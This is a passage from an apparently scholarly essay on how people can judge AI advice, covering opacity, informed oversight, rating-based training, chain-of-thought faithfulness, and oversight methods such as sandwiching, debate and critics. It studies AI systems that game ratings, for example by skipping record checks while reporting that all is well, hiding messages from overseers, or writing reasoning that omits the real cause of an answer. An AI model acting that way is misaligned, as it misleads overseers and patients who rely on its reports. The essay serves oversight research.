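| The operative reasons | Intact, but she can't compare her facts with the adviser's | Intact, but she can't compare forecasts | Intact, but she can't see which outcomes the adviser favoured |
| The adviser's extra evidence | Partly blocked | Weakened | Intact |
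| The meaning of the recommendation | Blocked, since she doesn't know what the adviser proposes | Blocked | Intact, but she has nothing definite to apply it to |

The sociologist Jenna Burrell classified opacity by its causes: deliberate secrecy, users' lack of technical skill, and the scale and workings of machine learning. Wood and Rebera draw on her work to separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice if, for example, engineers don't have time to examine all its connections before the next version replaces it. It is opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it at all. Wood and Rebera think that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

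Of the four things, the computation is the hardest to reveal, but it is also the one a judge can most easily do without. A hospital can share a test result or define "high risk" without explaining how the model computes its output. The operative reasons are harder to provide, since finding them may require some understanding of the computation.

Updates to an AI system can undo a user's understanding of it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) calls this problem update opacity. A doctor who has learned over two years that her software is too sensitive to old scars may not know whether the latest version still is. Hatherley considers several remedies, including ongoing reports on how the model is changing and updates designed to be compatible with earlier versions, but finds risks or significant limitations in each.

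### Whether an opaque forecast gives a doctor knowledge

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) calls opacity "straightforwardly problematic" when someone has to justify believing an output, because she can't evaluate everything relevant that led to it. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, develop this worry into an argument about a doctor whose opaque AI system predicts a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

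1. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, and he forms a true belief about the patient's risk from its output.
2. AI systems can malfunction, and he has no way to check whether this output is correct.
3. The stakes for the patient are high.
4. From his perspective, the belief could therefore easily be false, despite his evidence that the system works. He is lucky that it is true.
5. Knowledge is incompatible with luck.
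6. So the doctor does not know the patient's risk.

The fourth and fifth steps depend on what philosophers call a safety condition. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. For example, if a nurse copies a blood pressure from the wrong patient's chart and it happens to match the right patient's, the nurse's belief is true but not safe. Schmidt and colleagues use their own version, Safety\*, which they apply relative to the doctor's perspective. This makes a difference when the system is working perfectly, because its forecasts might then be safe in the ordinary sense even though the doctor can't tell from the output whether it is working perfectly that day.

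The stakes plausibly matter because they affect which possibilities a careful person may ignore. If one forecast in 200 came from an undetected fault, a doctor could ignore that risk when choosing a cough mixture, but it would be harder to ignore when a patient is deciding whether to go without chemotherapy.

A 2022 review, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Predict Risk of Recurrence*, found no evidence that any of the breast-cancer systems it covered had been used in clinical practice or validated in a real-world setting.

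One could object that the argument seems to rule out much ordinary medical knowledge. Doctors can't check by inspection whether a laboratory machine has measured a patient's potassium correctly, and such machines also malfunction. Schmidt and colleagues could answer that a laboratory can repeat the test on a new blood sample, whereas running the AI system again on the same data may only repeat the same mistake.

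Unlike a potassium reading, a forecast can't be checked against a single patient. If the system estimates a 12% risk that a patient's cancer will return, and it does, the forecast may still have been right, since cancer should return in about 12 of every 100 such patients. *Beyond Automation* asks whether a probability "can reasonably be treated as knowledge for this decision, in this patient".

But the doctor may not need knowledge in this sense. The expected-value formula requires probabilities, and he can allow for malfunctions when he sets them. Suppose that a faulty forecast carries no information, and that without a forecast he would put the risk at 30%. If one forecast in 200 is faulty, his estimate should be

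$$0.995\times 0.12+0.005\times 0.30\approx 0.121.$$

This is almost the same as the system's 12%. If a quarter of forecasts for patients like this one were faulty, the figure would be 16.5%, which could change the choice of treatment. Schmidt and colleagues may therefore be right that he doesn't know the risk, but this alone doesn't show he would be wrong to act on the forecast. He does need evidence about the adviser, enough to give him a reasonable idea of how often the system fails on such patients.

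### Replies that do without full transparency

The philosopher Uwe Peters holds that justified trust in an AI system does not require full transparency. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends one such view, computational reliabilism. It contrasts this view with a stricter standard, under which someone is justified in trusting an output only if she is shown how the system reached it and has reasons to believe that the system really did so in that way. The company BenevolentAI could provide both for its algorithm's choice of the drug baricitinib, because it had a graph showing how the algorithm came to favour that drug over others.

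Medicine often fails the stricter standard. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Alex London's argument that medical knowledge is often "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. On this view, people should test medical AI in much the same way. Many researchers have called for randomised trials of it.

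The comparison with drugs has limits, because every tablet from a batch contains the same compound, while an AI adviser recommends different things to different patients. A trial might show that patients do better on average when doctors use the adviser, without showing which of its recommendations were bad.

The two sides can agree that the system is reliable, that it sometimes malfunctions and that the doctor can't check its output. They disagree about whether his inability to check makes his belief too risky to count as justified or as knowledge. Schmidt and colleagues judge that risk by how easily the belief could be false from the doctor's perspective, while a reliabilist judges it by how often the process goes wrong, whether or not the doctor can see it happening.

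Someone could take a middle position, agreeing with Peters that the doctor doesn't need full transparency but still wanting more than a good track record, such as a warning when a patient is unlike those in the training data. Schmidt and colleagues themselves end with practical suggestions for improving doctors' position.

### Practical judgement with opaque systems

Wood and Rebera ask instead how a sensible person can act responsibly with a system she doesn't fully understand. They write mainly about military officers but think the argument also applies to medicine. Their answer relies on practical judgement, an ability to see what matters in a situation that no set of rules can fully capture.

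Their default is not to use an opaque system. An officer should consider one only if it clearly improves matters and simpler systems or direct human action would not be enough. She should also understand, at least minimally, what the system does and what mistakes it might make. If she understands only a little, she should limit where, when and for what purposes she uses it.

Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload can exhaust. In their example, a commander faces an enemy that is massing troops and drones but hasn't attacked. She can handle the present threats herself, but a second front would overwhelm her. Nobody above or below her has capacity to spare, and her simpler systems can't take over enough of the work. She might let an opaque system analyse surveillance data, or act only against incoming missiles, and save her own judgement for decisions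 that need it more.

An operator can also learn to judge the system itself. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler who notices subtle signs of what the animal is about to do. With experience, the operator learns what the system can do and when it is reaching its limits.

The comparison with a dog handler works best where feedback is fast. A handler soon finds out whether a dog has lost a scent, but an oncologist may wait years to learn whether a patient's cancer returns, and even then she learns about only one forecast. Daily use of the Epic Sepsis Model did not make its failure rate obvious to doctors.

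A tired commander also has to rely on her own judgement to estimate how much tiredness has impaired it. The people who solved law school problems with GPT-4o overestimated their own scores, even without the pressure of being under attack. Wood and Rebera accept that people with poor self-knowledge may have to be kept away from these decisions, but their superiors would then have to identify them.

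### When the judge knows less than the adviser

People's judgements can also shape the adviser, because developers often train AI systems on human ratings. The adviser gradually learns to produce whatever the raters approve of. A rater who lacks information the adviser has may reward advice that only looks good. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the task of avoiding this "informed oversight".

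Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalises the problem. A weak agent, A, produces an answer $y$, and a stronger agent, B, gives A a reward $B(y)$. B wants the reward to encourage A to maximise the answer's true value, $U(y)$, as well as it can. This works if $B(y)$ is as good an estimate of $U(y)$ as any A could make. But A may have thought of things while choosing $y$ that B never did, so the reward can go wrong even if B is more intelligent.

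One of Arbital's examples uses Sudoku, and a four-by-four grid is small enough to show the difficulty. Each row, column and two-by-two corner box must contain the numbers 1 to 4 once each. An adviser fills in three cells and claims that they belong to a complete solution:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 2 | | |
| **Row 2** | | | 3 | |
| **Row 3** | | | | |
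| **Row 4** | | | | |

The claim is false because the top row still needs a 3 and a 4, both of which must go in the top right box, and that box already contains a 3. A judge who looks only for clashes will still approve it, because no number appears twice in any row, column or box. If the adviser had written 1 instead of that 3, the claim would have been true, and the judge would have given it the same score.

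On a grid this small, the judge can work out the rest. On a very large one, she might find solutions, but most of them would not match the adviser's cells, so she would learn little about its claim. She could check the claim if the adviser showed her its complete grid.

That remedy is not always available. Arbital also describes an agent that should produce cat pictures without secret messages in them. The agent could prove that a picture contains a message by revealing it, but according to a comment on the page, there is no short proof that a picture contains none. Much advice includes similar claims that something is absent, such as "nothing in your records makes this drug dangerous for you". One counterexample would refute that claim, but the patient has to rely on the adviser to mention it.

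An obvious response is to reward the adviser for explaining itself. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's idea of rewarding an agent for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. This can fail when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the overseer would rate a plan 8 if she didn't know about a flaw and 3 if she did, and the agent gets a bonus of 2 for disclosing the flaw. The agent then gets a total of 5 if it discloses the flaw and 8 if it doesn't. A large enough bonus would make disclosure worthwhile, but according to the comment on the Arbital page, an agent that also chooses the action may then choose one because there is a lot to explain about it.

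Training on the errors that reviewers catch also changes which errors remain. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation will concentrate an AI system's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. If a system makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, a reviewer who catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones catches half overall. If training then removes every error she catches, five obvious and 45 subtle errors remain, and she will catch only about nine of those 50, or 18%. The system now makes half as many errors, but she catches a much smaller share of them even though her ability has not changed.

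### What ratings reward when the rater sees only part

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues work out what happens when developers train a system on ratings from people who see only part of what it does. They assume that a rater scores behaviour by how good she expects it to be, given what she saw and what she believes about the rest.

Let $J$ be the true average value of a way of behaving, $E^{+}$ the average amount by which raters overestimate it, and $E^{-}$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Its average rating is then

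$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^{+}-E^{-}.$$

An invented example shows how the three terms can differ. An AI system is supposed to check patients' records before it recommends a drug, and raters see only its final report.

| What the system does | True value | Overestimate | Underestimate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks thoroughly and reports briefly | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Checks less, to leave time for describing every check | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
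| Skips the checks and reports that all is well | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

The best behaviour gets the lowest rating, so training on these ratings would favour the worst. Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour with the highest rating is not truly the best, it must have a higher $E^{+}$ or a lower $E^{-}$ than the best behaviour to make up for its lower $J$. They call it deceptive inflation when the rating rises because raters overestimate the behaviour more, and overjustification when the system gives up real value in a way that makes raters underestimate the behaviour less, as in the second row. Neither requires an intention to deceive.

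Developers who knew exactly what each rater saw and believed could sometimes work out the true values from the ratings, but Lang and colleagues show that even this knowledge may not be enough. For example, a rater might believe that half of all clean reports follow a thorough check and half follow no check. If she rates a clean report 5, she may value a thorough check at 10 and no check at 0, or she may value both at 5. The developers can't find out which by collecting more ratings of clean reports, because both possibilities lead to the same score. They would have to let her see whether the system had checked.

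### Whether explanations help

Many developers have tried to reduce opacity by adding explanations to recommendations. The hope, as *Critical Engagement* describes it, is that doctors could treat an AI model somewhat as they would a colleague, assessing the reasons it gives and revising their own views accordingly.

Doctors and teachers do want such information. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about imaginary AI systems that recommended drug doses or course placements. The participants mentioned 12 kinds of information and 60 things they might do with it, from opening a patient's record to phoning a pharmacist. When asked what they would do after learning which variables a model used, one doctor could think only of trusting the application more.

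More trust is not better judgement, and interviews can't show whether explanations would lead anyone to accept fewer wrong recommendations.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues asked participants to judge the sentiment of reviews or answer law school admission questions, with advice from AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants. Explaining the advice made participants more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The car-price experiment produced much the same result five years later.

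Explanations helped more in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues. Across five studies, 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI system. Checking a suggested exit in a hard maze takes a long time, but much less if the system also marks the route. Participants who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions in hard mazes. The route made little difference in easy mazes, where participants could quickly check the exit themselves.

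Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld suggest a reason for these mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The marked route and the complete Sudoku grid both do this. A list of the words that most influenced a verdict on a review usually doesn't, because the reader still has to decide what the review means. Fok and Weld add that for most tasks, no method of explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

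A recommendation can include some claims that people can check directly and others that they can't. If the tumour patient's adviser points to a line in her biopsy report, her doctor can read the report and see whether the line is there. But if the adviser says she has a 90% chance of surviving ten years, no explanation will let him check that directly. He needs evidence about how the adviser's forecasts have turned out for other patients.

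If an explanation helps people verify advice, it can be worth some loss of accuracy. *Data over dialogue* points out that patients' health depends on how users respond to a system as well as on its accuracy, so a less accurate but interpretable system may sometimes produce better results. Suppose an opaque system is right 92% of the time and an interpretable one is right 88% of the time. Doctors wrongly reject 2% of the right recommendations from either system, but they correct a tenth of the opaque system's errors and half of the interpretable system's. They end up right in about 91% of cases with the opaque system and 92% with the interpretable one. The interpretable system leads to better results only because doctors correct a larger share of its errors, and many experiments with explanations have found no such difference.

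### Whether written reasoning shows the real reasons

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps may leave out whatever determined the answer, even though readers naturally take them to be the reasons for it.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what led to its answer by changing something that ought not to matter. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct choice was always labelled A. On new questions, the models chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning justified the choice on other grounds. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of 13 tasks.

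Newer models trained to reason at length did somewhat better, but not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions that a model could often answer without writing anything down. Written reasoning seems more informative when the model cannot do the task without it, as Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025. It is therefore useful evidence on some difficult problems, though all these results come from models that are now old. OpenAI has since reported that monitorability, the extent to which an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, fell in GPT-6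 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

An AI system can also give a correct recommendation but a wrong explanation for it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares this to holding a true belief by luck, and argues that people should not rely on systems whose successes are systematically lucky. But a wrong explanation doesn't prove that a success was lucky. The system may have used a sound method that its explanation doesn't describe, much as a good chess player may be unable to say why a move felt right.

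A person who only wants to judge an argument directly doesn't need it to be the adviser's real reason for its recommendation. A mathematician can check a formal proof whether or not the model found the theorem that way, and the tumour patient's doctor can check a quoted biopsy result even if it had no influence on the recommendation. But the doctor needs the adviser's real reasons if he wants to know whether it will give sensible advice about his next patient. If it recommended surgery because of the hospital logo on the scan, it might still give him an excellent argument about the tumour's grade, and he would have no warning of what it would recommend for a patient with a harmless tumour and the same logo.

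## Whether assistance can make up for missing abilities

A doctor who can't find out an AI adviser's real reasons can still get help judging its recommendations. Another AI system could look for flaws, a specialist could rule out one explanation of the symptoms, or a colleague could assess the patient separately. If such help works, someone who fails the layered checklist alone might pass it with help, as the tumour patient could once somebody told her about the harmless test.

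Assistance makes up for a person's missing abilities only if it raises her score above what she would get by accepting every recommendation unread. The same standard applies to people who judge unaided.

### Sandwiching

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can keep supervising AI systems that become more capable than they are. The problem is hard to study because someone has to know the right answers to score the supervisors. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts only score the result at the end.

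Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using published answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with a language model. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other covered short stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to search.

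| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People did better with the model than they did alone, and better than the model did alone. They reported several tactics, such as asking the model for individual facts before asking it the whole question, or asking it separately whether each option was true or false. For questions about the stories, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the text.

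The experiment was small and somewhat easier than real oversight. Each set of questions had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues left out the best one in each group, who did better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Even so, when their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

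### What the early success may have rested on

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* and found a pattern that fits badly with skilled cross-examination. On the exam questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, and the same was true in a replication. This may be because people talked for longer about harder questions, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the success could have come from participants simply giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

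A rough calculation shows how far that rule could go. The exam questions had four options. If participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, they would have scored about 57% alone, as they did. If they then accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those questions, their score would be

$$0.43+0.57\times0.57\approx0.75,$$

which is almost exactly what they achieved with the model. The match may be partly luck, since the model was probably weaker on the questions that people found hard. But it shows that the exam result doesn't require any ability to spot the model's mistakes. The rule can't explain the story questions as easily, because there people could search the text themselves.

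Using the rule is sensible and takes some knowledge of one's own limits, but its benefit depends on people having information that the model lacks. Once a model has all the information its users have, their 43% adds nothing.

### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions whose answers participants would seldom already know. The two-option questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Participants learned that the AI system was right most of the time but not always. It was right on exactly three questions in four.

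In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them also read the system's arguments for both options before the discussion. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting the system's original answers.

Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the system's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these 72, GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in what it told them, worked out the answer from the information it gave, or both. Participants in those 40 cases did judge the system's answer, but they relied on a weakness that better systems may not have. A system that is consistently wrong, or that deceives its users competently, does not contradict itself.

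The arguments for both options did not raise accuracy overall, but people who read them were more often right when the system was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found this in an unplanned, exploratory analysis.

The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and argument from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

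People who had only the answer scored 74% and those who also had the list scored 73%, both close to the system's own 75%. In the first of two waves of participants, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert to anything useful.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But confidence in wrong answers rose even in the second wave, where participants received a $15 bonus for each right answer.

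One of the Lojban questions shows how this can happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed in a single word. GPT-4 suggested, among other things, checking whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both options began with those words, so a participant who looked them up would have confirmed something GPT-4 had said, and might well have trusted its answer more, without learning which option was right. Checking a claim helps only if the claim is less likely to be true when the recommendation is wrong.

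Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, though two others did very badly. A group of ten is too small to show that the AI answers held anyone back, but these scores give no sign that the answers helped.

### Critics that point out flaws

The most direct remedy for missed errors is a critic, an AI system that reviews a recommendation and identifies its flaws. People then only have to confirm a flaw, which is easier than finding it themselves. Leike hoped for this with software bugs.

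Critics should be most useful for omissions. In the earlier example, the reader noticed only a fifth of omissions, and a report she passed still had a 17% chance of being flawed. If a critic independently notices 70% of the omissions she misses, that chance falls to about 6%. It stays at 17% if the critic is a copy of the adviser and overlooks the same things.

There is little evidence from studies with people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to find mistakes in AI-written code, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The paper also mentions a trade-off between how many problems a critic finds and how many it invents. A person using a very thorough critic therefore has to judge the critic's claims too. She can usually do this when a claim is about a specific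 line of code, but not when the claim is that a survival estimate is too optimistic.

### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. She relies on each system having a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and on lies being harder to defend than to refute, so she doesn't have to trust either system. If one system argued that the tumour patient should have surgery at once, its opponent could win by mentioning the test.

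*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology. For example, a debate on supersonic aircraft might be about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words.

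Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison condition called consultancy, participants questioned a single AI system that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, also found that human judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, particularly if they began with mainstream scientific views.

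These results are encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group began ten points behind the consultancy group and finished nine points ahead. With 507 people spread over five conditions, that final difference could be due to chance.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline. A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is worthless to anyone who simply believes it, whereas an adviser that people would use in practice is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any such method did better than people who just consulted a leading modern model that chose its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't fill that gap, because the researchers assigned the debaters and the consultant their sides.

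It also matters whether the debaters know something the judge can't find out. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. They also cite work in which neither side had such private access, and debate had no consistent advantage over letting an AI judge answer directly. This is consistent with the checklist, since a judge can learn facts she lacks from a debate but still has to weigh them herself.

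Some of the simplest additions to the debate worked best. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgements in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy. Among people who judged alone or in discussion groups, 61.3% were right after the debate, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. An organisation could act on the confident judgements and send the rest to somebody else, although only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident.

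Debate did not reliably improve accuracy when a weaker AI model replaced the human judge. With no beliefs planted beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not statistically significant.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sometimes no single person knows enough to judge a recommendation, but several people each know part of what is needed. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers.

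Each question has $K$ possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the organisers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in her field. If she says no, she has ruled out one wrong answer. Let $q$ be the share of these questions on which the AI system avoided the answer she ruled out, and let $A$ be the system's true accuracy.

1. When the system is right, it always avoids the ruled-out option.
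2. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the $K-1$ wrong options. The specialist has ruled out one of these at random, so the system avoids it with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$.
3. Together these give $q=A+(1-A)\frac{K-2}{K-1}$.
4. Solving for $A$ gives the estimate

$$\hat A=(K-1)\,\hat q-(K-2).$$

If a system chooses among four possible diagnoses and avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, it is right about 70% of the time, and people can calculate this without knowing the correct diagnosis in any case.

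Estimates based on rejections are less precise, so the organisers need $\left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)n$ rejections to match the reliability of $n$ fully correct answers. That is nearly four times as many for a system with 70% accuracy and four options, but 71 times as many for one with 20% accuracy and 16 options. The formula also magnifies the specialists' mistakes, because it multiplies $q$ by $K-1$. If $q$ is two percentage points too high, the estimate of $A$ is six points too high with four options and 30 points too high with 16.

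Yin and colleagues tested the method on exam questions, financial reports and medical abstracts, but they generated the specialists' answers from the known correct ones. The results therefore support the mathematics but do not show how reliably real cardiologists can recognize that a case falls outside their specialty. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers that includes the right one.

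Assistance mainly produces a track record, which helps people judge the system indirectly. A hospital can use it to see how often the system is right, but not whether to believe a diagnosis for a particular patient. A specialist can still settle an individual case if the system's diagnosis falls in her field and she rules it out.

### Evidence in place of a verdict

Another approach shows people what the adviser found but not what it concluded. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by asking people to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

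The fact-checker also gave a confidence score, based on how often it reached the same verdict when it repeated the task. On the 280 sentences where that score was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's output and compared their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. Individuals were right 69.3% of the time without help. Only a list of search results with word-for-word quotations from web pages significantly raised accuracy, to 73.3%. The list helped when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right and did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong.

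When the fact-checker was right, people were even more accurate with the versions that gave reasoning and verdicts, reaching up to 86%. But when the fact-checker was wrong, these versions made people significantly less accurate, which cancelled out the overall benefit. A version that set out the case for each verdict side by side, like a one-round debate, avoided this harm but didn't improve accuracy. People may have ignored it.

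When several people with the quotations voted on each difficult sentence, the people and the AI system together reached 91.3% accuracy. This is one of the few results in which people clearly improved on an AI system that was more accurate than they were. However, people decided only about 15% of the sentences, which were selected using the system's own confidence score.

In a later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. The same pool of people had more practice by then, and their accuracy without help had risen to 82.7% over the full set. Showing them the fact-checker's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Quotations supply knowledge, the first layer of the checklist, so it makes sense that they help less once people have learned to find the facts themselves.

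### Judging separately

An organisation can change when people see AI advice instead of improving what they see. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied on AI advice less often if they had to make their own decision first. The Hybrid Confirmation Tree goes further by never showing anyone the advice. A person and an AI system judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) recommends this method partly because at least one human approves every final decision.

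Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with ordinary advice, using more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Nobody had worked this way, so the researchers paired decisions that people had made alone and calculated what the tree would have produced.

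The difference came from how each method handled disagreement. In a typical 100 cases, the first person disagreed with the AI system in about 34, and the system was right in 21 of those.

| | Person sees the advice and decides | Second person decides separately |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer follows the AI when it is right (21 cases) | 34%, or 7.1 cases | 71%, or 14.9 cases |
| Final answer rejects the AI when it is wrong (13 cases) | 80%, or 10.4 cases | 47%, or 6.1 cases |
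| Right in total (34 cases) | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not they should have. The tree did better overall because it accepted more right answers, but it also accepted about seven of the 13 wrong ones. People who decided for themselves after seeing the advice accepted fewer than three.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. On these figures, the tree does more harm than ordinary advice if wrongly accepting an answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. A hospital that uses an AI system to check for dangerous overdoses should probably not adopt the tree, but a company might find it suitable for sorting customer reviews.

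The tree also needs people who are good at the task. If people are right with probability $p_H$, the system with probability $p_{AI}$, and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

$$p_Hp_{AI}+p_H^2(1-p_{AI})+(1-p_H)p_{AI}p_H.$$

When the system and people are each right 80% of the time, their combined accuracy is about 90%, better than either alone. When the system is right 90% of the time and people 60%, combined accuracy is 79%, so people would do better to accept all the system's recommendations. Berger and colleagues saw something similar with fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time. The tree did worse than AI advice with explanations in only three comparisons, all from that task.

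The tree replaces the ability to judge a recommendation with the ability to do the task oneself, which people are less likely to have when the adviser is far more capable than they are. It does let a hospital use scarce skill well. Second opinions were necessary in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so junior doctors could make the first judgement and a senior doctor could settle the disagreements.

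### What the adviser can do

An adviser can make its recommendation easier to judge by giving people something they can look up. The participants who asked for quotations from a story did better, as did the fact-checkers who read quotations from web pages. Recchia and colleagues' Lojban example suggests that the adviser should point to the claims that would change its recommendation if they were false, not just to claims that are easy to confirm.

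In such a recommendation, the adviser might recommend surgery to the tumour patient and cite the line of the biopsy report it relied on, which her doctor can read. It would give its estimate of a 20% chance that the tumour is aggressive, and explain that surgery is better only if she would accept less than a 13-point drop in her chance of survival to avoid certain side effects. It would also list a test that could settle whether the tumour is aggressive. It would warn that neither she nor her doctor can check the survival figures from her records, and name the study or specialist they could use to check them. She would still have to decide how much the side effects matter to her, but she would know that the recommendation depends on that judgment.

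AI companies already ask their models for some of this. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence, and to support people's independent thinking. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, asks models to express uncertainty when that would or should affect what the user does.

The fact-checking experiment suggests that stating uncertainty honestly, though clearly better than false confidence, may not be enough to keep people from following wrong verdicts. People saw the system's confidence as a word and a percentage, for example "low (65%)". On the difficult sentences, where confidence was lowest, people who saw a verdict and its confidence score still followed wrong verdicts too often. The same scores were very useful for deciding which sentences to leave to people. A confidence score may therefore be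 more useful to whoever assigns the work than to the person doing it.

The experiments provide less evidence about the other suggestions. None isolated the effect of stating assumptions or of telling users that they can't check something. A patient given such a warning could phone a pharmacist, or could learn to ignore it like any other disclaimer.

### Who judges the helper

An obvious objection is that people have to judge the helper too. If the patient can't tell whether her adviser is right, she presumably can't tell whether its critic is right either, and she would have the same problem with a critic of the critic.

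When a helper gives a person something she can check without trusting it, she doesn't need another helper to judge the first. If a critic reports that a program fails when the input is zero, she can run the program with that input, even if the critic is unreliable or malicious. She can likewise look up a quotation, or ask her doctor whether a medical test exists. But if the helper reports no problem, she has nothing to check and must rely on its track record.

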